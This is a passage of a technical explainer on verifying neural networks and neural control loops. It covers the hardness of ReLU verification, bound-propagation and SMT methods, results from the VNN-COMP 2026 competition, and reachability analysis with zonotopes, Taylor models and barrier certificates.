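Even with a requirement and a well-defined range of inputs, a tool still has to check the network itself. Many networks consist of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU is on if its weighted sum is positive, and it then outputs that sum. Otherwise it is off and outputs zero. Once the tool has fixed every unit as on or off, the network only adds and multiplies by constants, so linear programming, a fast standard method, can determine whether any permitted input leads to a forbidden output. But n units allow up to 2ⁿ combinations, and *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that checking them one by one is practical only for very small networks.

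Katz and colleagues also presented a proof that the problem is NP-complete. A problem is in the class NP if a computer can quickly confirm a "yes" answer when given the right hint. Here "yes" means that some permitted input produces a forbidden output, and the hint can be the on-off setting of each unit. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, in the sense that a fast method for any one of them would provide a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

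The proof turns 3SAT, an NP-complete problem, into a network. Each condition in 3SAT requires at least one of three statements to be true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y − z) equals 0 if all three statements are false and 1 otherwise. The network computes this for every condition and adds the results. The total equals the number of conditions only if all of them hold, so a tool that could always decide quickly whether the network can reach that total could also solve 3SAT quickly.

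Sälzer and Lange (*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, 2022) found and repaired gaps in this proof, including one in the step that forces each input to be 0 or 1. They also showed that the problem remains NP-hard (at least as hard as any problem in NP) even for networks with a single output and one hidden layer, meaning one layer between input and output. The difficulty comes from the choice of whether each ReLU is on or off. If the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit, computing time grows only moderately with the size of the rest of the problem.

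The difficulty of verification also depends on the number of inputs. Suppose the braking network has two inputs, distance and speed, and one hidden layer of 50 units. Each unit switches between on and off along a straight line in the plane of distances and speeds. Fifty lines divide a plane into at most 1,276 regions, so at most 1,276 of the 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) on/off combinations can occur. More inputs allow more regions. For n units, ℓ layers and d inputs, simple enumeration takes on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) steps. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that no method can do essentially better in general, assuming the widely held conjecture that 3SAT requires exponential time.

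A deep network can be hard to verify even with a single input. Two units can compute 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½), which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Feeding the result into a second identical pair produces two peaks, and a third pair produces four. Thirty pairs use only 60 units but produce a graph with more than a billion straight pieces. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) proves that verification is NP-hard even with one input and one output, and *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) concludes that narrow layers alone do not make the problem manageable.

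These results describe the worst case. The ACAS Xu networks have 300 ReLUs each, which allows about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, yet Katz and colleagues proved several properties of them. One was that the advice is always "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away. For many units, their tool did not need to consider both cases separately. For example, the unit described earlier, −0.1d + 0.2v + 1, never goes below zero for distances up to 30 metres and speeds of at least 10 m/s, so the tool needs to consider only one case there.

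A tool that tries every combination will eventually finish with the right answer, but the computation required can be prohibitive. For hybrid automata, no algorithm is guaranteed to do this, and the same undecidability returns once the network controls a plant. In the 2025 revision of their report, Bloomfield and Rushby note that methods for guaranteeing robustness had scaled only to relatively simple systems, and not to the object detector of a self-driving car.

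### Rounding

The proofs described so far assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. In the common 64-bit floating-point format, adding 1 to 10¹⁶ and then subtracting 10¹⁶ gives 0, because the format cannot represent 10¹⁶ + 1. A property that holds for the ideal network may therefore fail in the installed one. The verification tool can also make rounding errors. Katz and colleagues define their method over the real numbers but run it in floating-point arithmetic for speed.

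Small rounding errors matter most when the system uses the network to choose between options. Each ACAS Xu network scores five options, from a strong left turn to a strong right turn, and the system issues the one with the lowest score. If a left turn and a right turn have almost the same score, an error in the last digit can reverse the turn. For the car, an error of a millimetre in the distance estimate is harmless if the proof leaves a metre to spare. Engineers can prove the requirement with a margin larger than the worst rounding error, or include the rounding in the model. Both take extra work but are possible in principle, and conventional control software needs the same care.

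### No designed parts to reason about

SafeCap could check interlockings despite their huge number of states because engineers had designed them around signalling principles that the tool could check one update at a time. In the level crossing, the signal and the lock have different jobs. A neural network has layers and units, but engineers did not give each one a specific job, so they cannot write a requirement for the seventeenth unit and prove it separately.

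Engineers can still treat the whole network as one part with a contract, as Zheng and colleagues recommend. Reasoning from parts to the whole is difficult in conventional systems too, and Sifakis notes that, despite intensive research, no automated method does it with a reasonable amount of computation. Yusuf and Gaaloul found that learned versions of control models had on average 25.7 percent more core building blocks and 20.5 percent more connections than conventional versions. These figures come from block diagrams and do not measure how hard a proof would be. An extra block with a known function may even make a proof easier.

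Bloomfield and Rushby see lack of understanding as the fundamental problem. Testing alone cannot establish the very low failure rates that aircraft require, so engineers also examine the design until they can give reasons why it contains few or no faults. They have to show that the specification satisfies the requirements, that the implementation satisfies the specification, and that anything in the implementation that does not derive from the requirements is harmless. An engineer can identify a library function in conventional software that nobody asked for, but nobody can tell which weights in a neural network serve a requirement and which are by-products of training.

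Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that developers can't rely on keeping faults out of learned components and should guard them with simpler components. They acknowledge that researchers have begun to link groups of artificial neurons to recognisable concepts, but think this falls well short of the understanding that assurance requires.

A formal proof can replace some of this understanding. The proof by Manzanas Lopez and colleagues covers every starting position in its ranges, although nobody can explain the individual weights. Components that are not learned can also be opaque. An optimisation program computed the ACAS X table, and no engineer knows the reason for every piece of advice in it, yet Jeannin and colleagues could check it against conditions that people understand.

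A proof covers only the property and the conditions that someone wrote down. An engineer who understands a braking rule can also predict what it will do on a slope that the specification left out. Bloomfield and Rushby's argument is therefore strongest for perception, which has neither a specification nor a model, and weaker for small controllers with measurable inputs. Better methods of interpreting networks would also weaken the argument.

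### Retraining

A proof about a neural network applies to one set of weights, so it does not cover the new weights that retraining produces. When a programmer changes one rule in a conventional program, tools can often limit the new work to the proof obligations that involve that rule, but retraining can change every weight at once.

Standards for critical systems avoid the problem by forbidding changes after certification. According to Sifakis, aircraft makers stockpile enough microprocessors for an estimated 50 years of production. He contrasts this with Tesla's monthly software updates, which he considers a breach of those standards. But the National Academies consider retraining necessary for systems in open worlds. When a new kind of vehicle appears on the roads, developers have to collect data on it, retrain the perception system and adapt the controls. If they freeze the network to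 preserve the proof, the car may never learn to recognise the new vehicle.

If updates are occasional, developers can repeat the verification before each release. That is realistic if verification takes a week and updates are monthly, but not if they are hourly. A network that keeps learning while the car drives has no final set of weights to check in advance. Engineers would have to verify each update before it takes effect, or prove that no update the learning procedure can make will break the requirement.

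## How can a neural network's output be bounded for a whole region of inputs?

Once training has fixed a network's weights, an engineer can choose a region of inputs and ask whether every input in it produces an acceptable output. For the braking network, the region might be all distances from 10 to 30 metres combined with all speeds from 10 to 20 m/s. Verification tools compute output bounds that hold for the whole region instead of testing individual points. A network with two units is enough to show how they compute these bounds.

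### Intervals

The network has one input x, between 0 and 2, and two ReLUs with outputs p = ReLU(x) and q = ReLU(x − 1). Its output is y = p − q. Up to x = 1, q is zero and y equals x. Above x = 1, q grows as fast as p, so y stays at 1. The true range of y is therefore 0 to 1. Suppose y is a braking command, as a fraction of full force, and must never exceed 1.2. The network meets this requirement, but a tool has to prove this from the weights.

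Interval arithmetic computes a lowest and a highest value for each quantity in the network. Here p lies between 0 and 2. Since x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, q lies between 0 and 1. The lowest possible y is therefore 0 − 1 = −1, and the highest is 2 − 0 = 2. These bounds are sound, meaning that the true range lies inside them, but they are too loose to prove the limit of 1.2. They are loose because interval arithmetic does not account for the fact that both units have the same input x. For y to reach 2, x would have to be 2 when the network computes p and no more than 1 when it computes q.

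Splitting the region at x = 1 gives the exact output range. In the left half q is off, so y = x. In the right half both units are on, so y = x − (x − 1) = 1. This works because the tool simplifies the formula before substituting numbers. Interval arithmetic alone would still give 0 to 2 for the right half. With pieces of width w, its upper bound there is 1 + w, so it needs five pieces to prove the limit of 1.2. That takes little computation for one input, but dividing each of ten inputs into five would produce almost ten million pieces.

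### Straight lines

Linear bound propagation keeps track of the shared x. It encloses each undecided ReLU between two straight lines, one never below the unit's output and one never above it. CROWN is the best-known method of this kind. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain the version in their tool α,β-CROWN in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*. If the sum z that enters a ReLU can range from a negative value ℓ to a positive value u, the upper line runs from 0 at z = ℓ to u at z = u. The lower line is αz, where the slope α can be any number from 0 to 1. If z cannot change sign, the unit is always on or always off and needs no approximation.

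In the example, p equals x exactly. For q, the sum x − 1 ranges from −1 to 1, which gives

α(x − 1) ≤ q ≤ x/2.

For an upper bound on y, the tool subtracts the lower line: y ≤ x − α(x − 1). The right-hand side is largest at x = 2, where it equals 2 − α. A slope of α = 0 gives 2, which is no better than interval arithmetic. A slope of ½ gives 1.5, and a slope of 1 gives the true maximum of 1. For a lower bound, the tool subtracts the upper line and gets y ≥ x/2, which is never below 0, the true minimum.

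Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so a tool can adjust the slopes to find the tightest one. α-CROWN, the optimised version, adjusts them using gradients, much as training adjusts weights. If it stops early, the bound is looser than it could be but still sound.

In a deeper network, the tool works backwards from the output. It writes the output as a weighted sum of the units in the last layer and replaces each unit by its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of its weight. It then substitutes the formula for the previous layer, and repeats this until only the inputs remain. The result is one linear formula, whose extreme values over a box of inputs are easy to calculate. Li and colleagues say that this takes about as long as one backward pass in training. The tool also needs ℓ and u for every hidden unit, which it can get by running the same procedure on the part of the network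 leading to that unit.

### Branch-and-bound

Even the best slope may not be enough. If x can range from −1 to 2, the true range of y is still 0 to 1, but p is now undecided too. Its upper line is (2/3)x + 2/3, so

y ≤ (2/3)x + 2/3 − α(x − 1).

This bound equals 2α at x = −1 and 2 − α at x = 2, so raising the slope α loosens the bound at x = −1 and tightens it at x = 2. The best slope, α = 2/3, gives an upper bound of 4/3, which is above the limit of 1.2.

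Branch-and-bound cuts the region in two, bounds each part separately, and cuts again wherever the bound is still too loose. If the tool cuts this region at x = 0.5, then q is off throughout the left part and y is at most 0.5. In the right part p is always on, so a slope of 1 gives an upper bound of 1, and the proof needs no further cuts.

With several inputs, the tool also has to choose which one to cut. Li and colleagues describe two common rules. One cuts the input with the widest range. The other, which they often prefer, cuts the input whose variation moves the linear bound most. A graphics processor (GPU) can bound tens of thousands of pieces at once.

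Splitting the input region into smaller pieces is impractical for images. Even a 32-by-32-pixel colour image has 3,072 input values, and halving the range of each would produce 2³⁰⁷² pieces. Tools instead branch on the network's units, assuming that a given ReLU is on in one branch and off in the other. The β in α,β-CROWN refers to a way of including these assumptions in the linear bounds. The search must end because the number of on/off combinations is finite.

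### SMT-based search

Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues presented in 2017, takes a different approach. It is a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which searches for values that meet a list of conditions. To verify the network, an engineer lists the conditions that a counterexample would meet: x lies between 0 and 2, p = ReLU(x), q = ReLU(x − 1), and p − q is greater than 1.2. If the solver shows that no values meet all these conditions, the requirement holds.

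Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear conditions. At first it ignores the ReLU relations, so it might try x = 2, p = 2 and q = 0. It then corrects values that violate those relations. Here q should be 1, but correcting it lowers y to 1, and a counterexample needs y above 1.2. If corrections to a unit keep failing, Reluplex considers the unit's on and off cases separately. When q is off, y equals x, which is at most 1, and when q is on, y is 1, so there is no counterexample. By postponing such splits, Reluplex often avoids checking most of the on/off combinations. Several of the same researchers later developed its successor, Marabou.

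Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe a newer tool in this tradition, NeuralSAT. When a combination of on and off settings leads to a contradiction, solvers of this type record which settings caused it and never try them together again. If only two units out of 300 are responsible, one such record eliminates a quarter of all combinations. NeuralSAT detects contradictions using over-approximations of the network, so it has much in common with branch-and-bound. It also runs on a GPU. Li and colleagues argue that SMT-based methods scale poorly because they make little use of GPUs, which is a fair criticism of the older tools.

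### What the answers guarantee

A verification tool can return "proved", "refuted" or "unknown". A "refuted" result should come with a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network on it, but a "proved" result is only as reliable as the tool. A sound tool never returns "proved" for a false property, and a complete one always returns "proved" or "refuted" if it has enough time. Interval arithmetic and linear bounds without branching are sound but incomplete. Reluplex and branch-and-bound over the units are both sound and complete for ReLU networks, at least in exact arithmetic.

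When a tool reaches its time limit, the result is "unknown", which is no evidence that the property holds or fails. Even if the tool has proved 99 percent of the pieces, a counterexample could still lie in the last 1 percent. An engineer therefore has to treat the property as unproven for that region, or try again with more time, a smaller region or a network that is easier to verify.

### The ACAS Xu benchmark

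For years, the standard test for these tools was a set of 45 ACAS Xu networks. Each has six layers of ReLUs and about 13,000 parameters (weights and constants). Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for them. One forbids the advice "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Four of the properties apply to all 45 networks and six apply to a single network each, for a total of 186 verification problems.

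Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) write in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the original running times ranged from seconds to days and that some problems never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. They proved the property in 139 cases and refuted it in 47. Part of the improvement comes from faster hardware.

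SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, searches for counterexamples and computes linear bounds but does not branch. It solved 92 of the 186 problems, which gives an idea of how much branching contributes.

### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP has compared verification tools every year since 2020. The main track in 2026 had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems, and 13 tools took part. α,β-CROWN won, as it had in 2025, and solved 3,164 problems (93.8 percent). Almost a third of the problems came from one benchmark with a tiny network for classifying sentences. Excluding that benchmark, α,β-CROWN solved 90.9 percent. Vibecheck came second overall and solved 92.1 percent of all problems, while PyRAT and NeuralSAT each solved just under 80 percent.

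The results differ greatly between benchmarks. These are the winner's:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Problems | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG-16, a large image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
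| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

A network's size is evidently a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The tool solved every problem for a network with 138 million parameters, although some of those problems allow changes to only one pixel. It failed on more than a third of the problems for transformers about 2,000 times smaller. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, multiply computed values with each other, and linear bounds fit products less well than they fit ReLUs. The traffic sign results are the most discouraging for road vehicles. No tool proved any of the 45 properties, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36.

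The percentages also depend on how people chose the problems. Participants voted on which benchmarks to include, and the team behind α,β-CROWN proposed seven of the 24. But some proposers removed problems that simple methods could solve. For another benchmark, Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness problems with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. About 5 percent timed out overall, and 14 percent timed out for one network. He then chose many of the slow and unsolved problems for the benchmark, and the winner solved only 38 of its 60.

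### Wrong answers

Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect. Agate, an unfinished tool, gave 955 incorrect answers. Its developer attributes invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum 58 and α,β-CROWN one. Five tools had none, including Vibecheck and PyRAT.

These counts combine two types of error. An invalid or missing counterexample is a false alarm or a formatting problem, whereas a false proof could lead someone to install a dangerous network. False proofs are also harder to detect, because the organisers generally don't know the right answers and notice a false proof only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. On the vision transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, 77 more than the winner. These may be correct, but the competition provides no check on the extra proofs, because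 the proposers had removed most of the problems with known counterexamples and no tool found any in the rest. ACT had ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks.

Some answers counted as "proved" are not meant to be proofs. SobolBox samples the network and searches for extreme outputs, and its developer calls its positive verdicts "high-confidence but unsound". For some large networks, NNV, another entrant, uses a statistical method that gives only a probabilistic guarantee.

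Independent checks matter for tools like Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant. Its clean record is encouraging, but the competition tests it on only a few thousand problems. Ladner and colleagues eventually want to require every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check. Engineers would then no longer have to trust the tool itself, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

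### What a local robustness proof leaves open

Most of the image benchmarks concern local robustness, where the region is a small box around one image and each pixel value may change by a limited amount. As the previous section explained, a robustness proof does not show that the label is right.

Researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which a tool has proved robustness. One of Kaulen's networks correctly labels 83.5 percent of the images in CIFAR-10, a collection with ten everyday categories. Its certified accuracy is 66.0 percent when each pixel value may change by up to 2 steps out of 255. The corresponding network for changes of up to 8 steps has a certified accuracy of 35.5 percent, and it mislabels more than 40 percent of unaltered images. These networks were trained to make proofs easier, so ordinary ones would probably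 have lower certified accuracy.

Certified accuracy covers only the test images and a small box of inputs around each one. A photograph taken a moment later usually lies outside the box, because a small camera movement changes many pixels by large amounts. The MetaRoom benchmark models camera movement directly, and α,β-CROWN proved 93 of its 100 properties. But the movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre, which a car at 20 m/s covers in half a microsecond.

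The box also contains many images that no camera would record, because it lets each pixel vary independently. A network may fail on one of these images and still work well on the road. Robustness proofs are most informative about small, deliberate changes to an image, and only if the attacker keeps those changes within the box.

Proofs can be more useful when the inputs are measurements. Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment maker, supplied three networks that estimate the remaining life of a mechanical part from sensor readings. Some of the properties to be checked require the estimate to stay within an expected range whenever the readings lie in given ranges, which an engineer can relate to maintenance. Seven tools solved all 62 problems, proving 45 properties and refuting 17. The ACAS Xu properties have a similarly clear meaning, but each covers only one piece of advice. Whether two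 aircraft collide depends on a series of such decisions, each of which changes the inputs to the next.

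## Can the reachable states of a system with a neural controller be computed?

The search used for conventional systems also works for a loop with a neural controller, with one change. Instead of applying a control rule that an engineer wrote, the tool bounds the network's output, as in the previous section. It repeats these steps:

1. Bound the controller's output over the current set of states.
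2. Put that set and those bounds through the plant's equations to get a set that contains every possible next state.
3. If the new set contains an unsafe state, stop and report a possible violation. Otherwise make it the current set and go back to step 1.

The engineer chooses the number of rounds, called the horizon, in advance. If the tool reaches the horizon without finding an unsafe state, the system is safe for that many steps.

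### How errors accumulate

Suppose a car is moving towards a barrier x metres away, where x starts between 1 and 2. At each step, a network with a single unit outputs the movement u = −0.5·ReLU(x), and the distance becomes x + u, so a negative u moves the car closer. The car collides if x falls below zero. Because x is positive, the unit is active and the car covers half the remaining distance at each step. The true reachable sets are therefore [0.5, 1] after one step and [0.25, 0.5] after two, and the car never hits the barrier.

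A tool might instead treat x and u as independent. Over the starting set, u lies between −1 and −0.5, so adding the bounds of x and u gives [0, 1.5]. The lower end combines x = 1 with u = −1, but the network outputs u = −1 only at x = 2. In the second round, u lies between −0.75 and 0, and the result is [−0.75, 1.5], so the tool reports a possible collision that can't actually happen.

The bounds on u were exact in both rounds for the set the tool was using, so better bounds on the network alone would not help. The error came from combining those bounds with x, and each later round started from a set that was already too large. The true set halves in width at every step, while the computed set becomes one and a half times as wide.

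### Splitting the starting set

One remedy is to cut the starting set into pieces and run the analysis on each. With four pieces of equal width, the one nearest the barrier is [1, 1.25]. There u lies between −0.625 and −0.5, so the next set is [0.375, 0.75], and the set after that is [0, 0.5625]. The other three pieces stay further from the barrier, so the four runs prove that the car is safe for two steps. The margin is zero, so proving that x stays strictly above zero would take five pieces.

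Longer horizons need far more pieces. In this example, three steps take 13 equal pieces and ten steps take 29,524. The number of pieces also multiplies with each added state variable, as it did with each network input. Cutting the range of each of six variables into four parts gives 4⁶ = 4,096 runs.

Moderate splitting is fast on graphics processors. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) describes DiffReach, a tool that runs on them. In one test, splitting into eight pieces reduced the volume of the reachable set by 70 percent, while the running time rose from 2.1 to 4.8 milliseconds. The gain was smaller for a model of a ten-joint robot arm with 40 state variables. With 512 pieces, the computed range for the arm's tip shrank by 13 percent in one direction and 27 percent in the other, and it was still about one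 and a half times as wide as the range that 100,000 sampled runs covered. The smaller gain is not surprising, since 512 pieces are only enough to halve the ranges of nine of the 40 variables.

### Keeping the link between state and action

The tool can also avoid the error without splitting, by keeping track of how u depends on x. It writes the starting distance as x = 1.5 + 0.5a, where a can be any number from −1 to 1. The network's output is then u = −0.75 − 0.25a. Both formulas contain the same a, so their sum is 0.75 + 0.25a, which ranges over exactly [0.5, 1]. The next step gives 0.375 + 0.125a, or [0.25, 0.5].

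Shared factors like a also link state variables to each other. In the earlier example of a car braking from two seconds away, the box of gaps and speeds caused a false alarm because it included a 20-metre gap at 20 m/s. If the tool writes the speed as 15 + 5a and the gap as 30 + 10a, the gap is always twice the speed, so the set excludes that impossible combination. A set like this, in which every variable is a constant plus multiples of shared factors, is called a zonotope.

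Zonotopes alone can't represent a unit that is on for some states in the set and off for others. Suppose the controller is u = −ReLU(x − 1.5), so the car moves only if it is more than 1.5 metres away. A car that starts in the nearer half of the set stays where it is, and one that starts in the farther half moves to exactly 1.5 metres, so no single straight-line formula in a gives the next position. The true next set is [1, 1.5], but treating x and u as independent gives [0.5, 2]. Tools deal with this problem in several ways.

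#### Star sets

A star set is like a zonotope, but its factors must also satisfy linear conditions. NNV, one of the tools in VNN-COMP, uses star sets. In the example, NNV can split the set into two stars, one with a ≤ 0, where the next distance is 1.5 + 0.5a, and one with a ≥ 0, where it is 1.5. Together they give exactly [1, 1.5]. Each star records which starting states it came from, so the link is preserved.

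The number of stars can double at every undecided unit, and the doubling continues over successive time steps. NNV therefore also has an approximate mode, which keeps a single star and encloses each undecided unit's possible input-output pairs in a triangle. The unit's output gets its own factor, which the conditions bound in terms of a but do not determine exactly.

#### Taylor models

A Taylor model consists of a polynomial in the starting variables and an interval that covers the polynomial's error. The simplest polynomial is a straight line. For the controller that moves only beyond 1.5 metres, a tool can enclose the ReLU between two parallel lines, which gives a next distance of 1.375 + 0.25a, plus or minus 0.125. The resulting range is [1, 1.75], which is looser than the star-set range but tighter than [0.5, 2]. The term 0.25a keeps part of the next distance's dependence on the starting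 variable, but the interval keeps none of it and tends to grow from step to step.

Verisig, an early tool for neural controllers, handles networks whose units apply a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Because the sigmoid is the solution of a simple differential equation, Verisig can turn the network into a hybrid automaton, which an existing tool analyzes with Taylor models. Verisig 2.0 computes Taylor models for the network directly, and a tool called POLAR applies polynomial arithmetic to the whole loop.

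DiffReach computes the controller's bounds with CROWN, the linear method from the previous section, and the plant's motion with Taylor models. Shen and Chou point out that similar earlier tools typically converted the Taylor model to plain intervals before passing it to the network, which discarded how the current state depends on the initial state. DiffReach passes the Taylor model itself to the network, and it requires CROWN's upper and lower lines to have the same slope so that the result is also a Taylor model.

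The plant moves continuously between commands. DiffReach holds the command constant, computes a polynomial that approximates the motion over a short interval, and guesses an interval for the error. It then puts both through the plant's equations. If the resulting error fits inside the guess, the guess is a valid bound and DiffReach can tighten it. If not, it tries a larger one.

The error intervals can still grow too large. For a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) under a neural controller, Shen and Chou found that the computed sets typically had 1.9 times the volume that sampled runs covered. When they extended the horizon fivefold, the ratio rose to 18.6. That figure understates the problem because it excludes the 42 percent of cases in which the bounds grew to infinity. Splitting the ranges of the drone's three tilt and heading angles into eight pieces reduced the ratio to 6.2 and the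 share of cases with infinite bounds to 24 percent.

The largest test of DiffReach, published in May 2026, had six quadrotors pulled towards each other as if by springs, with a total of 72 state variables. DiffReach computed 100 steps, or two seconds of flight, in 0.2 seconds, and its position ranges were on average 1.37 times as wide as those from sampling. The test measured speed and tightness, and did not include a safety proof for a neural controller.

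#### Polynomial zonotopes

A plant's equations often multiply variables. Air resistance, for example, grows with the square of speed. If the speed is 15 + 5a, its square is 225 + 150a + 25a². An ordinary zonotope can't represent the a² term, so the tool has to replace a² with an independent value between 0 and 1. A polynomial zonotope allows powers and products of the shared factors, so it represents the formula exactly. CORA, a widely used reachability tool, works with polynomial zonotopes.

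Other functions, such as the sigmoid, still need a polynomial approximation. Most tools use a Taylor polynomial, which matches the function at the centre of the set and becomes less accurate towards the edges. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) instead uses a Chebyshev polynomial, which spreads the error over the whole set. For the function 1/(1 + 25x²) between −1 and 1, a Taylor polynomial of degree 10 gives an enclosure 30 million times as wide as the true range, while the Chebyshev enclosure is 1.3 times as wide.

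A higher degree makes the Taylor enclosure even worse, because a Taylor series converges only up to a fixed distance from its centre, which depends on where the function becomes infinite for complex x. For 1/(1 + 25x²) this happens at x = ±0.2i, so the series centred at 0 diverges for distances greater than 0.2, although the function is smooth for all real x. Sigmoids have the same limitation. If a controller blends two modes with a sigmoid that goes from 10 to 90 percent over 0.44 metres, no Taylor polynomial centred at the switching point can give a usable bound more than about 0.31 metres to either side. Chebyshev polynomials have no such limit, though wider sets require higher degrees.

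Xie and Alanwar report that changing only the type of polynomial moved some closed-loop requirements from "unknown" to "proved". The gain depends on the plant and the controller. In 280 paired runs on two standard oscillator models whose equations are already polynomials, both versions returned identical sets.

#### Hybrid zonotopes

A hybrid zonotope adds factors that can only be −1 or 1. In the example, one such factor can represent whether the car starts in the nearer or the farther half, so a single object describes both cases exactly. This only postpones the splitting, because the solver that later checks the set for unsafe states may have to try both values of each added factor.

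*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) applies hybrid zonotopes to controllers that remember earlier inputs. This memory is part of the state, and a tool that treated it as independent of the plant would make the same mistake as one that treated x and u as independent. The method computes a set of pairs, each made up of a starting state and the state that follows it t steps later. Keeping only the pairs with a permitted starting state gives the reachable set, and keeping only those with an unsafe later state gives every starting state that leads to an unsafe one.

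The paper's main example, from March 2026, is a pair of carts connected by springs, with four state variables. A network with eight memory units controls the carts, and another with four stands in for the carts themselves. The sets are exact up to the fifth time step, when they need nine two-valued factors. If an engineer limits that number, the method encloses the remaining units in triangles, starting with the smallest triangles. The paper gives no running times. Its sets are exact for the two networks, but it does not show how closely the second network matches real carts.

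### Working backwards

The tool can also work backward from the unsafe states to find which states lead to them. If none of the permitted starting states is among these, the system is safe. If the plant is nondeterministic, the tool needs to distinguish states that may lead to an unsafe state from those that must.

Suppose the car uses the first controller, which covers half the remaining distance at each step, but can also be pushed up to 0.1 metres in either direction each time. The car may then collide within one step if x is below 0.2, within two steps if it is below 0.6, and within three if it is below 1.4. The last of these sets overlaps the starting set, and a car that starts at 1 metre can indeed collide, by moving to 0.4, then 0.1, then −0.05.

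If the aim is to get within half a metre of the barrier without hitting it, the engineer needs the states from which the car will succeed whatever the push. For a single step, these are the distances from 0.2 to 0.8 metres. From 1.2 metres, the car can succeed only with a favourable push.

An approximation of the set of states that may lead to a collision must not leave any out, but it can safely include extra states, since the worst outcome is a false alarm. For the set of states that must reach the goal, the approximation can leave states out but not add any, because a single wrong state would invalidate the proof.

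*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, March 2026) presents methods for finding both the states that may lead to a collision and the states that must reach the goal. For the first set, the tool starts with the whole operating region and bounds the predecessors of the unsafe states within it. This gives a smaller region where the bounds are tighter, so the tool repeats the calculation there until the improvement becomes negligible. On a model of an aircraft's orientation, repeating the calculation reduced the volume of the set about 200-fold. For the second set, the tool proposes a box of candidate states and computes forwards to confirm that all of them reach the goal.

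FABRIC combines the two directions. It computes most of the steps forwards from the starting set and the last few backwards from the goal or the unsafe states, and then compares the sets where they meet. These are the times in seconds for the largest of three controllers on each benchmark:

| Benchmark | State variables | Steps | Forwards only, both proofs | FABRIC, reaching the goal | FABRIC, avoiding unsafe states |
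|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA, an oscillating cart | 4 | 20 | 3.3 | 16.7 | 8.9 |
| Unicycle, a simple car model | 4 | 50 | 2,928 | 385 | 409 |
| Aircraft orientation | 6 | 10 | 7,223 | 10,659 | 4,182 |

A forward run answers both questions at once, while FABRIC needs a separate run for each, so its two times must be added for a fair comparison. FABRIC is then almost four times as fast as the forward run on the car model, where it computes only the last three steps backwards. It takes about twice as long on the aircraft model and nearly eight times as long on the cart. The engineer also has to choose how many steps to compute in each direction, and Akinwande and colleagues leave automating that choice to future work.

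### Barrier certificates

For conventional systems, an inductive invariant made it unnecessary to compute the reachable states. A barrier certificate does the same for systems with continuous variables. It is a function B that assigns a number to every state and meets three conditions:

1. B is zero or negative in every permitted starting state.
2. B is positive in every unsafe state.
3. If B is zero or negative in a state, it is also zero or negative in every possible next state.

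If B starts at or below zero, it can never become positive, so the system can never enter an unsafe state. For a plant that moves continuously, the third condition becomes a limit on how B changes as the plant moves.

For the car that covers half the remaining distance, with no pushes, B(x) = −x works. It is negative between 1 and 2 metres and positive beyond the barrier. If x is at least zero, the next distance, 0.5x, is also at least zero, so the third condition holds. This proves that the car is safe forever, whereas four-way splitting proved it for only two steps. With pushes of 0.1 metres, B(x) = −x fails the third condition, for example at x = 0.1. No other function would work either, because a real collision is possible.

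The third condition concerns a single step, so errors do not accumulate over time. But a tool has to check it for every state where B is zero or negative. That region is usually much larger than the starting set, so the tool may have to split it into many pieces.

Finding a suitable B is often the harder part. Developers commonly train a second network to serve as B and use a verifier to check the three conditions. If the verifier finds a state that violates one of them, the developer adds that state to the training data and retrains the network. Such a violation does not show that the system is unsafe, because the system may never enter that state, as with the memory bit in the level crossing. A failed search for B therefore does not establish whether the system is safe.

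### Searching the whole loop at once

Branch-and-bound made the verification of single networks much more practical. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) extended it to complete control loops. Its tool, CLIPPER, combines all the time steps into a single large computation in which copies of the controller alternate with copies of the plant's equations. It encloses each nonlinear part of the plant between linear bounds, as CROWN does with a ReLU, and can then bound a later state directly in terms of the starting state.

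By default, CLIPPER bounds each state variable one step ahead and combines the bounds into a box, which is quick but discards the relationships between variables. It recomputes a step from the start, with those relationships intact, only when the box for that step is too large to prove the requirement.

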